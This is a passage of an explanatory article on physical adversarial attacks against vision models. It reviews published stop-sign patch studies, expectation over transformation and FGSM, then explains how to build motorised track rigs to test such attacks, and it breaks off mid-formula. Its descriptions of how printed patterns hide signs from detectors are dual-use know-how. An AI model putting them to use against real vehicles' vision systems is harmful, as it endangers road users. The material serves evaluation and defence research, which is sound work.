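# Physical test rigs with moving tracks for evaluating adversarial attacks on vision systems

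## What are physical adversarial attacks, and why test them on moving objects?

A physical adversarial attack is a pattern or object that someone places in front of a camera to cause errors in the software that processes its images. Researchers study these attacks by building and photographing them. When the camera is on a car or drone, its distance and angle to the object keep changing, so an attack that works in one photograph may fail in the next. A *test rig* is equipment that sets and records the relative position of the camera and target. A rig with a moving track carries one of the two along a known path, so researchers can film the same approach repeatedly.

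Physical adversarial attacks grew out of work on *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Early examples were digital images in which software had changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An *adversarial patch* is a printed or displayed pattern, usually visible, placed in a scene to make a vision model err. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues laid a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. The sticker changed the model's label for the scene from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

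The running example here is a stop sign with a patch on it. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) says stop signs recur in the literature because missing one could cause a crash and because earlier attacks used one, which makes results easier to compare. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that a vandal could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. That is a fair point about how much of a threat stickers are, but the sign is still a useful test object because it is flat, comes in standard sizes and is something common vision models are already trained to recognize.

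The definition of a successful attack depends on the type of software. A *classifier* assigns one label to a whole image, so a person or another program must first crop the image to the sign. An *object detector* takes the whole scene and draws a box around each object, with a class and a confidence score. The patch hides the sign if no box labelled "stop sign" scores above the threshold. A *tracker* links detections or image regions across video frames into one moving object. Many trackers keep following an object through a few frames without a detection, so a patch that hides the sign only occasionally may have no effect.

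### From pixels to print and back to pixels

The patch begins as an array of pixels. An optimisation program runs a picture of the patched sign through the model, reads the score for "stop sign", and adjusts the patch's pixels to lower it, often hundreds of times. A printer then prints the patch, but it can reproduce only some of the colours that a screen can show. Sun, shade or headlamps change how bright the ink looks. The lens projects the sign onto the sensor, where its size depends on distance and its shape on viewing angle. The sensor samples the image on a grid of light-sensitive cells, adds noise, and blurs anything that moves during the exposure. The camera's processor reconstructs the colours, adjusts the brightness and usually compresses the frame. Finally, the vision software resizes the frame to fit the model's input, and the model computes its output.

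A *digital test* skips nearly all of this because software adds the attack to the pixels of a stored image. In a *physical test*, a real camera photographs the real object. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction by whether an attack alters the pixels after the camera has formed the image, or alters the object or the light reaching the camera before then. The difference between an attack's effect in the two tests is called the *digital-to-physical gap*.

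An attack that works on a digital image can fail simply because the image is printed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a test that used 113 handheld phone photographs of six printed images. The faint perturbations from two standard digital methods were lost in printing, and the model classified the photographs correctly.

Distance weakens an attack by making the sign smaller in the image. The sign's width in pixels equals the camera's focal length (also in pixels) times the sign's real width, divided by the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 76 cm wide appears 10 pixels wide from 76 metres, about 60 from 12 metres, and about 250 from 3 metres. At 10 pixels, a patch's fine detail is lost, however well it was printed.

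### Expectation over transformation

If a patch must survive many views, the obvious remedy is to optimise it over many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this *expectation over transformation*. An ordinary attack looks for a small change that fools the model on one fixed image. Their method instead chooses a distribution $T$ of simulated changes of view, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness, and looks for the altered image $x'$ that maximises

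$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right]$$

where $t$ is one simulated change and $y$ is the wrong label that the attack aims at. A penalty keeps the altered object close in appearance to the original, and the method measures that closeness after the simulated change, as the model would receive it. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step the program draws a fresh batch of random ones and improves the pattern on those. Brown and colleagues trained their patch in a similar way, over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations.

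In simulation, a classifier gave 1,000 altered flat images the intended wrong label in 96.4% of random views on average, and 200 textured 3D models in 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. A turtle designed to be classified as a rifle received that label in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and the correct one in 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the counts were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

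The method covers only the conditions its designers thought to simulate. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that without a perfect model of the physics, they can only approximate the true distribution of photographs. A wider distribution also tends to require a more conspicuous pattern. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists commonly used ranges, including rotation by up to 15 degrees either way and scaling between 0.25 and 1.25 times, which is a fivefold range of sizes. When a camera approaches a sign from 76 metres to 3 metres, the sign's apparent size grows about twenty-fivefold.

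### Stationary and dynamic tests

Wang and colleagues sort physical tests by what moves. In a stationary test, neither the camera nor the object moves, as when a shopper holds a product with an adversarial patch under the camera of an automatic checkout. In a dynamic test, the camera moves past a fixed object, as on a surveillance drone; the object moves past a fixed camera, as in video surveillance; or both move, as in traffic.

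Most tests are stationary. The survey's table labels 36 of its 38 attacks on image recognition "static" and two "dynamic". These labels are rough. The 36 include the best-known stop-sign attack, even though its inventors tested it from a moving car as part of a debate over whether such attacks work during motion at all.

### The dispute over distance

The argument began with a convenient way of testing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial examples on office paper and photographed them with a phone for *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Many still fooled a classifier, but the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and the researchers didn't deliberately vary the distance.

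In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues varied the viewing distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They used three standard methods to alter 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, aiming to fool YOLO, a fast object detector. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference.

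They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen, recording two frames per second. One altered sign was labelled a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They concluded that a car taking a running majority vote over its frames would make the right decision.

The evidence was weaker than the title implied. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints, which left an attack little room to show an effect. The trend with distance was also inconsistent, since one pattern, computed against a classifier and coarser in texture, worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. All three methods optimised for a single image and used nothing like expectation over transformation. The experiment therefore showed that the attacks of the time were sensitive to distance, but Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could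 build one that was not.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018, first version 2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues optimised posters and stickers for a stop sign using a mixture of real photographs and simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone might miss physical effects. They noted that there was no standard method for evaluating physical attacks and proposed a two-stage one.

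In the laboratory stage, they photographed the sign from 15 set positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle and gave the altered sign the intended wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45". For the drive-by stage, they put a phone camera in a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They also drove past a clean sign, which the classifier labelled correctly in every sampled frame.

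A full-size poster succeeded in all 15 laboratory positions and in all the sampled drive-by frames. Stickers in the style of abstract art succeeded in all 15 positions and 84.8% of frames. Against a second classifier, similar stickers succeeded in 12 positions and 87.5% of frames. A design that imitated graffiti succeeded in only 10 positions, and all five failures were at 5 or 10 feet, the near end of the range. Fifteen photographs are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that attacks may not always weaken with distance.

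All of these numbers are for classifiers, and the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand. Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected to this in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017). They ran the other group's pictures and videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (a slower, usually more accurate design that first proposes regions and then labels them). Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts and considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

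Their explanation depends on how the images are cropped. The classifiers took inputs of 32 by 32 pixels. If a sign is 60 pixels wide in one frame and 250 in another, cropping tightly to it and shrinking both crops to 32 pixels gives the classifier nearly the same picture twice. This removes much of the effect of distance before classification and, for a flat sign, much of the effect of angle too. A detector's boxes, by contrast, fit loosely, so the pattern lands in a different place each time, and the sign's surroundings influence the result.

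Eykholt and colleagues later tested the sticker attack with looser, partly random crops. On average, one classifier gave the intended wrong label in 70% of cases and the other in 60%. Careful cropping had raised the attack's success rate but did not account for all of it.

By December both groups had reported physical attacks on detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made three stop-sign patterns that all worked in digital tests on video. They printed the patterns, drove past them, and counted the frames in which Faster R-CNN detected each altered sign and a real one standing nearby. For one pattern, the detector found the altered sign in 65% of frames and the real one in 58%. For another, the figures were 43% and 48%. Only the most heavily altered pattern made a clear difference, with the altered sign detected in 37% of frames and the real one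 in 74%.

The detector missed signs with the second pattern in 57% of frames, but it missed the clean signs almost as often, so testing only the altered signs would have overstated the pattern's effect. The comparison was also uneven, since the clean signs measured 20 inches across and the altered ones 30.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) filmed a real stop sign covered with a full-size poster or marked with two rectangular stickers. They started filming 30 feet (9 metres) away and stopped when the sign left the camera's view. They had optimised the poster and stickers against YOLO v2, then tested them unchanged on Faster R-CNN. Success was the share of frames in which the detector did not find the sign.

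| Attack and place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, laboratory | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, laboratory | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

This showed that a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a detector through most of an approach. *ShapeShifter* (2018), written at about the same time, reports an attack on Faster R-CNN with openly visible patterns. The size of the effect in Eykholt and colleagues' tests is harder to judge because their tables give no count for a clean sign. Some of the misses might have occurred without the pattern, especially for Faster R-CNN, which ran with a detection threshold of 80%. The stickers also did badly whenever part of the sign was out of the picture. Eykholt and colleagues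 left moving vehicles and complete driving systems to future work.

All this is history. The detectors date from 2018 or earlier, and the percentages say little about current ones.

### What a rig adds to a drive-by video

None of these studies describes a motorised track. The researchers held the camera or drove with it, and a car never repeats an approach exactly. Eykholt and colleagues' laboratory formula pairs each altered image with a clean one taken from the same distance and angle. Frames from separate drives can't be paired this way, because speed and light change between runs and the tenth frame of one video shows the sign from a different spot than the tenth frame of the next.

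A track lets testers pair clean and attacked frames even when the images are taken in motion. The carriage first runs past the clean sign to record the *baseline condition*, which is the same scene and motion without the attack. The tester then attaches the patch and sends the carriage down the same path at the same speed, so every frame has a partner from the same recorded position. Repeating the clean run several times also shows how much the detector's output varies without any deliberate change.

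Recording the position of each detection matters as much as repeating the test. An attack success rate of 72.5% still leaves 59 frames out of 215 in which YOLO v2 found the sign. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reports that in early detector tests, the sign was detected only at about 3 to 4 feet, too close for a car to react. The same number of detections at the far end of the approach could have given a slow car time to brake, but the success rate would have been identical.

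## How is a rig with a track and a controller built?

To pair clean and attacked frames, a rig needs a carriage that can repeat the same path and a record of the carriage's position when the camera took each frame. Engineers solved both problems long ago for factory automation, and the parts are standard catalogue items, but researchers rarely use them to test adversarial attacks. Most move the target by hand or by remote control, or drive past it. The closest thing to a track in their work may be the camera mounting rail, roughly 7 feet (2.1 metres) long, in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019).

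Space engineers built the best-documented laboratories with motorised tracks, and use them to rehearse *rendezvous*, the approach of one spacecraft to another. Most of the examples below come from those laboratories because in a rendezvous, as in a drive towards a stop sign, a camera approaches an object while software interprets the images.

### The parts

Suppose the camera moves and the stop sign stays still. The track is a straight rail that lets the carriage move only along one line. Suppliers sell a rail together with its drive as a *linear stage*. The rail has to be very straight, because a bump that tips the camera by one degree shifts the sign by about 17 pixels in an image with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

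A motor moves the carriage that holds the camera, using a toothed belt or a rotating screw. Belts suit long, fast runs, while screws are usually slower but position the carriage more precisely. The motor must supply a force equal to the moving mass times the acceleration, plus friction. Accelerating a carriage and camera with a combined mass of 5 kg at 1 m/s² takes only 5 newtons before friction, so a small motor is enough.

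The *motion controller* is the electronics and software that drive the motor along a planned path. It relies on a position sensor, usually an *encoder*, which counts evenly spaced marks as they pass. An encoder on the motor shaft is cheap, but it can't detect when the belt stretches or slips. An encoder that reads a strip along the rail measures the carriage's position directly. Good encoders may be the only position sensors a rig needs. *AstroSLAM* (2022) reports that, for a robot arm mounted on a linear stage at Georgia Tech, the encoders in the stage and the arm's joints were enough to position the end of the arm with an error below a millimetre.

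The target mount has to return each sign to the same place after a swap, which locating pins or a rigid frame can ensure. A screen avoids the swap. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a laboratory test that used life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities as targets and a digital screen to show every patch in exactly the same position. But a screen emits its own light and doesn't depend on a printer's inks, so it leaves out two of the changes that weaken a printed patch.

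The camera should be the one the vision system will use in service, or as close to it as possible. Industrial cameras are easier to work with than phones because most let the operator lock the exposure and trigger each frame with an electrical signal.

The spacecraft laboratories have put the most effort into lighting. *Lessons from a Space Lab* (2022) reviews several of these laboratories. At Stanford University's Testbed for Rendezvous and Optical Navigation (TRON), ten light boxes around the walls imitate the soft light that the Earth reflects. Each is a diffuser plate over hundreds of LEDs, with adjustable colour and brightness. A metal halide arc lamp simulates the Sun, and black curtains cover the windows and any light boxes not in use.

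A stop-sign rig could use the same lamps, but it should not copy the black background, which suits a satellite, because a sign normally stands in front of a street. The German facility described below can project pictures of the Earth onto the curtains behind its target, and a stop-sign rig could project a street scene in the same way.

The last part is a recording computer. It stores the images, the measured positions and the lamp settings, each with a time stamp.

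### Which motions can each design repeat?

A straight rail is the simplest of the five designs compared in the table. A *planar gantry* is a rail that slides along a second, perpendicular rail, so the carriage can reach any point in a rectangle. A *six-axis* robot arm can set all three coordinates of position and all three of orientation, within its reach.

| Design | Motion it can repeat | Main limitation |
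|---|---|---|
| Linear rail | Approach or pass along one line | Angle changes only as the line dictates |
| Turntable | Rotation of the target about one axis | Distance stays fixed |
| Planar gantry | Any path across a flat rectangle | No change of height; needs a rotating mount to set viewing angle independently |
| Robot arm on a rail | Position and orientation together, over the length of the rail | Cost, and uneven speed in some arm positions |
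| Remote-controlled vehicle | Long or curved paths, indoors or out | Path and speed differ from run to run |

A linear rail can vary the viewing angle as well as the distance if it passes to one side of the sign, as a road does. If the rail is offset by one metre, the camera sees the sign from 11 degrees off centre when it is five metres away along the rail, and from 45 degrees when it is one metre away. The rail cannot change the angle while keeping the distance the same, but a tester can do this by putting the sign on a turntable. Turning the sign by 30 degrees gives the camera the same outline as moving the camera 30 degrees around it. The lighting differs, though, because the sign also turns relative to the lamps, so a glossy patch may catch a reflection in one case and not in the other.

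Robot arms offer the most freedom, but in certain positions, called *singularities*, the joints would have to turn extremely fast to move the end of the arm a short way. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (Banker, Wozniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to slow the joints as the arm nears a singularity and stop them if it gets too close. That protects the robot but would ruin a run meant to hold a constant speed, so the planned path has to avoid singularities.

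A remote-controlled car needs no track and can turn corners, but a person can't steer it along exactly the same path each time. A tracking system can record the car's position so that testers can compare frames from nearby positions, but it can't guarantee that any two frames match. Full-size vehicles add cost. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports tests of patches on three cars, some parked and some moving, filmed from the air. The expense, including aviation approval and staff, and conditions the researchers couldn't control kept them from testing every combination of lighting, motion and patch.

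### How the controller makes a run

An ordinary encoder measures how far the carriage has moved since power-on, but not where it started. The controller therefore begins by *homing*, which means driving the carriage slowly towards one end until it trips a switch, then setting that position to zero. If the switch trips two millimetres late, every position recorded until the next homing is off by two millimetres, and clean and attacked runs won't line up unless both took place after the same homing. Some encoders measure absolute position, so rigs that use them don't need homing.

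The operator then sets a speed profile. Usually, the carriage accelerates at a constant rate, holds a constant speed and brakes at a constant rate, so a graph of speed against time is a trapezium. The abrupt changes of acceleration at the trapezium's corners shake the camera. Many controllers can round off these corners, which makes the run slightly longer.

During the run the controller uses *position feedback*, which means that it measures the rig's actual position and uses the measurement to correct the motion. Many times a second it subtracts the measured position from the planned one to get an error $e$, and sets the motor's effort $u$ by a rule such as

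$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

The first term grows as the carriage falls further behind. The second builds up if a small error persists, for instance from friction, and the third damps the motion so that the carriage doesn't overshoot. An engineer chooses the three constants $K$ to suit the mass on the carriage, by trial or calculation, and should check them again after fitting a heavier camera.

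Feedback reduces position error but doesn't eliminate it. The carriage usually lags slightly behind its planned position while it accelerates, so the recording computer should store the measured position rather than the planned one. Switches near both ends of the rail should cut the motor's power if the carriage overruns.

### How long must the rail be?

The length of the rail depends on the test speed. A carriage that starts from rest and accelerates at $a$ reaches speed $v$ after a distance of $v^2/2a$. To reach 1.5 m/s at 1 m/s², it needs 1.5² ÷ 2 = 1.125 metres, and braking at the same rate takes another 1.125 metres. If testers want a 1.5-metre stretch at constant speed, the rail needs 1.125 + 1.5 + 1.125 = 3.75 metres of travel, plus the length of the carriage and some margin at the ends. The carriage covers the constant-speed stretch in one second, during which a camera at 30 frames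 per second takes about 30 frames, one every 5 cm.

At a fixed acceleration, doubling the speed quadruples the run-up distance. The figures in the table are for an acceleration of 1 m/s² and one second at constant speed. The last column gives the distance the carriage covers in 33 milliseconds, the interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

| Speed | Run-up | Total travel | Distance in 33 ms |
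|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.03 m | 0.31 m | 0.8 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 3.75 m | 5 cm |
| 3 m/s | 4.5 m | 12 m | 10 cm |
| 8.9 m/s (20 mph) | 40 m | 89 m | 30 cm |

The last row shows the top speed of Eykholt and colleagues' drive-by tests. Accelerating at 5 m/s² would cut the run-up from 40 metres to 8, but it would need five times the force and jolt the camera much harder. Even slow driving is therefore hard to reproduce at full size on an indoor rail, so experimenters usually use a scale model at a lower speed.

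A test of how an attack depends on distance can also use frames from the run-up and the braking stretch, as long as the computer records the carriage's position for each frame. Constant speed is needed when the test measures the effect of speed itself, for example through motion blur.

The rail's length also limits how much the sign can grow in the image. If the camera starts 2 metres from the sign and stops half a metre away, the sign becomes only four times as wide, compared with about 25 times in the drive from 76 metres. To match the drive with only 1.5 metres of travel, the camera would have to stop about 6 cm from the sign, where many lenses could not focus and the sign would not fit in the frame. Testers with a short rail can divide the approach into several runs, moving the sign or changing its size between them. A 25-metre rail that ends one metre from the sign covers the whole range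 in a single run.

### Matching each frame to a position

A frame is useful for comparison only if its recorded position is right, and that depends on timing. The encoder and the camera often run on separate clocks, which drift apart. The camera's time stamp may also mark when the image reached the computer, some milliseconds after the exposure. At 1.5 m/s, a timing error of 33 milliseconds shifts the target's recorded position by about 5 cm.

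The effect of this error depends on whether the delay is constant. If every timestamp is 33 milliseconds late, every position is off by 5 cm, but clean and attacked runs at the same speed can still be compared frame by frame because both have the same error. A constant delay does matter when testers compare runs at different speeds, because the position error changes with speed. If the delay varies from frame to frame, the paired frames no longer match, and the mismatch adds noise unrelated to the patch.

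The most reliable remedy is a *hardware trigger*, in which the controller sends the camera an electrical pulse each time the carriage reaches a preset position. The camera then takes frames at nearly the same positions on every run, whatever the speed. The alternative is to let the camera and controller record independently, timestamp their data with a shared clock, and estimate the carriage's position at each exposure from the encoder readings just before and after it.

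Testers can measure a constant delay by running the carriage past a mark in both directions. A late timestamp shifts the mark's apparent position in the direction of travel, so the two readings differ by twice the speed times the delay. At 1.5 m/s, a delay of 33 milliseconds produces a difference of 10 cm, which is easy to see.

Delays are harder to handle when software has to act on the images during the run, because it can't wait until afterwards to line up the records. Banker and colleagues plan to correct each late measurement with a filter that adds the change a motion model predicts between the moment of measurement and the present. Their laboratory was still under construction when they described it, so they had no results from it.

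### What the spacecraft laboratories built

The ORION laboratory at Florida Tech has a planar gantry with a workspace of 5.5 by 3.5 metres, a top speed of 0.25 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² (Nguyen, Sandidge and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing Satellite Geometry via Accelerated 3D Gaussian Splatting*). It can reach full speed in about 3 cm, which leaves nearly all of its travel for measurement, and cross the longer side in 22 seconds. ORION has two pan-tilt mounts, one for the target and one for the approaching spacecraft. Both can turn without limit about a vertical axis and tilt up to 90 degrees either way, and one can also move across the floor.

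Nguyen and colleagues used the laboratory to build three-dimensional computer models of a mock satellite from photographs, and did not test attacks. They photographed the satellite every 10 degrees around a circle, then filmed it as it turned, doing each at 10% and at 100% of the lamp's brightness. Low-reflectivity black paint covers the walls and floor, and blinds and curtains keep out daylight. The procedure would transfer easily to tests of attacks. With a stop sign, for example, the gantry could hold the distance constant while the angle changed, then hold the angle constant while the distance changed. At 0.25 m/s, however, such tests would reveal little about the effect of motion blur.

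TRON at Stanford uses two robot arms. One hangs from a track and holds the camera, and the other stands on the floor and holds a model of a satellite. Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* that the track is 6 metres long and the room measures 8 by 3 metres.

Testers at the TRON laboratory need the *ground-truth pose*, the measured position and orientation of the target relative to the camera. Encoders alone don't provide this because they track the arm, not the target bolted to it. TRON therefore also uses *motion capture*, in which cameras around the room locate small markers on the target and the test camera.

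*Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) describes an early version that used ten motion-capture cameras but not the robot's own sensors. Its pose labels had errors on the order of centimetres and degrees. A one-degree error in the camera's recorded direction moves the line of sight by 10 cm at 6 metres.

The Stanford engineers then combined the two kinds of measurement in a two-step calibration, described in *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025). They first estimated the small constant errors in the robots' joint angles. Next they estimated the fixed offset between the end of each arm and the object it carries, using readings from the robots and twelve motion-capture cameras, and merged the two estimates statistically. Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking*,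 report that after calibration the laboratory can reproduce a commanded pose with accuracy on the order of millimetres and thousandths of a degree. Pauly and colleagues warn that calibrating motion-capture systems carefully can be tedious and slow.

The more accurate labels allowed a comparison that the older ones could not have supported. Park and D'Amico simulated two approaches in orbit and, for every five seconds of flight, made both a computer-generated image and a laboratory photograph of a half-size model in the same pose under matching light. On the approach where the target stayed far away and turned about one axis, a neural network's average orientation error was 2.4 degrees on the generated images and 17.2 degrees on the photographs. When they combined the network with a filter that tracks motion over time, the error on photographs settled below 2 degrees, which labels off by a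 degree or so could not have tested well.

The longest track belongs to the German Aerospace Center. *European Proximity Operations Simulator 2.0 (EPOS)* describes two six-axis robots, one of them on a 25-metre slide, and a computer-based monitoring and control system. Banker and colleagues say the simulator can reproduce an approach from 25 metres down to contact. A carriage that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² could reach at most 5 m/s on a rail of that length, and would have to start braking as soon as it reached that speed.

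Rigs can be smaller than this. Pauly and colleagues list two laboratories with robot arms and motion capture, one at the University of Surrey that measures 3 by 2 metres and one at the University of Luxembourg that measures 5 by 3 metres. A stop-sign test needs even less equipment because a flat sign facing a straight rail requires only accurate distance and a steady camera. A linear stage with a good encoder can provide both without a robot arm.

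### A laboratory rig with digital attacks

In a study from City, University of London, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) combined a motorised rig with adversarial attacks, though the attacks were digital. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* describes how they trained a neural network to estimate a satellite's pose from a single image, then built a second network to detect tampering with the image.

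A robot arm moved a camera in a straight line towards a stationary, one-ninth-scale model of the Jason-1 satellite. Motion capture recorded the positions of both 120 times a second, while the camera took 30 frames a second. The team matched each frame to a pose by time stamp. They made three sets of 750 images, covering distances of 3.12 to 2.57 metres, 2.30 to 1.75 metres and 1.56 to 1.02 metres. After allowing for the model's scale and the difference between the real and simulated cameras, they treated these as approaches from 51 to 42 metres, 38 to 29 metres and 26 to 17 metres.

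Matching each frame to the nearest motion-capture reading was easily accurate enough at this speed. If the camera recorded without a break, 750 frames took 25 seconds and the arm moved at about 2 cm per second. If the clocks agree, the nearest reading is within about 4 milliseconds of each frame, and the camera moved less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time. At 1.5 m/s, it would move 6 mm.

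The attack never passed through a lens. Software altered the stored photographs with the *fast gradient sign method*, which computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ the true pose and $\theta$ the network's internal settings. $L$ measures the network's error, and its gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase that error. Every pixel shifts by the same amount $\epsilon$, which ranged from 0.01, a faint change, to 1, a gross distortion. So this was a digital test on real photographs. The method also uses the true pose to compute a new pattern for every frame, whereas the pattern on a printed object is fixed. Wang, Aouf and colleagues say that how to carry out such attacks physically "still needs to be explored".

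The team removed another part of the physical scene by cutting the satellite out of each photograph and placing it on a black background. The laboratory data still included real light on a real surface, sensor noise and measurement errors. These are worth testing because the team had trained both networks only on computer-generated images.

Without an attack, the pose estimator's position error was slightly larger on the photographs than on generated images, and its orientation error was much smaller. The satellite did not turn and the camera moved along one line, so orientation hardly varied in the photographs, which probably made it easy to estimate. Under attack, position estimates got much worse, while the orientation error typically stayed below one degree. Orientation may be hard to attack, but the narrow range of poses explains the result equally well. A turntable under the model would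 have helped to separate the two explanations.

The attack detector looks for unusual patterns in how much each of 1,000 values inside the pose estimator contributed to its output. In the laboratory test, an attack began at random with a probability of 0.2 and continued for the next ten frames. Across all frames, attacked and clean, the detector classified 100% correctly for $\epsilon$ of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, 98.44% at 0.05 and 90.44% at 0.01.

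The paper reports an average of 96.29%, and 99.21% for a similar test on generated images. The values in its own table average 97.78% and 99.52% over all five attack strengths, so the published figures slightly understate the detector's performance. They match the averages for the three weakest strengths alone.

A bigger problem is that a single accuracy figure combines missed attacks and false alarms. If the 0.2 probability applied to each clean frame, roughly 70% of the frames were under attack, and a detector that raised the alarm on every frame would have scored about 70%. At the weakest setting, where accuracy was 90.44%, the errors could be mostly missed attacks or mostly false alarms. The difference would matter to an operator, because a false alarm might abort a safe approach, while a missed attack could end in a collision.

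The team also used the pose estimator to steer the camera, but only in simulation. In the laboratory, the robot arm followed its planned line whatever the estimator's output was. The simulated camera started 60 metres from the satellite and was meant to stop at 10 metres. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, twenty attacked frames in a row made it miss its stopping point wherever in the approach the attack began. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, it reached that point in every reported run.

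## Does a result from a small rig hold at full size and real speed?

The team at City, University of London, treated 55 cm of camera travel as a nine-metre approach to a real satellite. A tester with a model stop sign could convert road distances similarly. The geometry is simple, but light, lenses and vehicles don't all scale the same way, and few experiments have checked whether an attack's success rate stays the same at full size.

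### Scaling size, distance and speed

The rule for a sign's width in the image, $w = fW/Z$ for focal length $f$ in pixels, real width $W$ and distance $Z$, comes from the *pinhole* model, which treats a camera as if all light entered through a single point. On the same model, if the sign moves sideways at speed $v$, its image smears during an exposure of $t$ seconds by

$$b = \frac{fvt}{Z}$$

pixels. The *scale factor* is the ratio of a length on the rig to the same length in the real situation. Multiplying $W$, $Z$ and $v$ by the same scale factor leaves both results unchanged, because the factor appears above and below the line and cancels.

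For example, a 0.75-metre sign might pass sideways at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. In the image, the sign spans 1,000 × 0.75 ÷ 20 = 37.5 pixels and blurs by 1,000 × 15 × 0.01 ÷ 20 = 7.5 pixels. A one-tenth-scale model passing at 1.5 m/s, 2 metres away, gives the same two values. Because distance and speed shrink together, events also take as long on the rig as on the road, so a tracker receives the same number of frames.

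Many stages can't reach 1.5 m/s. At 0.25 m/s, the top speed of the ORION gantry, the model sign would blur by only 1.25 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure. To restore the full blur, the exposure has to be six times as long, or 60 milliseconds. The frame rate also has to drop to a sixth, or the sign will move too little between frames.

| | Full size | One-tenth model | One-tenth model, slow stage |
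|---|---|---|---|
| Sign width | 0.75 m | 7.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Distance | 20 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Speed | 15 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Exposure | 10 ms | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| Frame rate | 30 per second | 30 per second | 5 per second |
| Width in the image | 37.5 pixels | 37.5 pixels | 37.5 pixels |
| Blur | 7.5 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 7.5 pixels |
| Movement between frames | 25 pixels | 25 pixels | 25 pixels |

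In the slow version, the longer exposure collects six times as much light, which the tester can offset with a grey filter that passes one-sixth of it. The run also takes six times as long, so any setting in the vision software expressed in seconds, such as how long a tracker keeps a lost object in memory, no longer matches road conditions. The tester has to multiply such settings by six or play the recorded frames back to the software at the original rate.

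Blur is a much smaller problem when the camera moves straight toward the sign. The sign's image widens at $fWv/Z^2$ pixels per second, and the scale factor cancels here too. At 15 m/s and 20 metres, the full-size sign widens by less than 0.3 pixels in 10 milliseconds. A slow stage is therefore adequate for much of a head-on approach, but less so for a roadside sign that the camera passes at close range.

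A smaller rig also needs much less rail. At one-tenth scale, a one-second run at the equivalent of 20 mph needs 1.7 metres of travel instead of 89, assuming an acceleration of 1 m/s² in both cases. The whole drive from 76 metres to 3 metres shrinks to 7.3 metres.

### What does not shrink with the model

A real lens is not a pinhole. It has an opening of some diameter $A$, and objects nearer or farther than the distance $Z_0$ at which it is focused become blurred. For objects much farther away than the lens's focal length, the blur is roughly

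$$fA\left|\frac{1}{Z_0}-\frac{1}{Z}\right|$$

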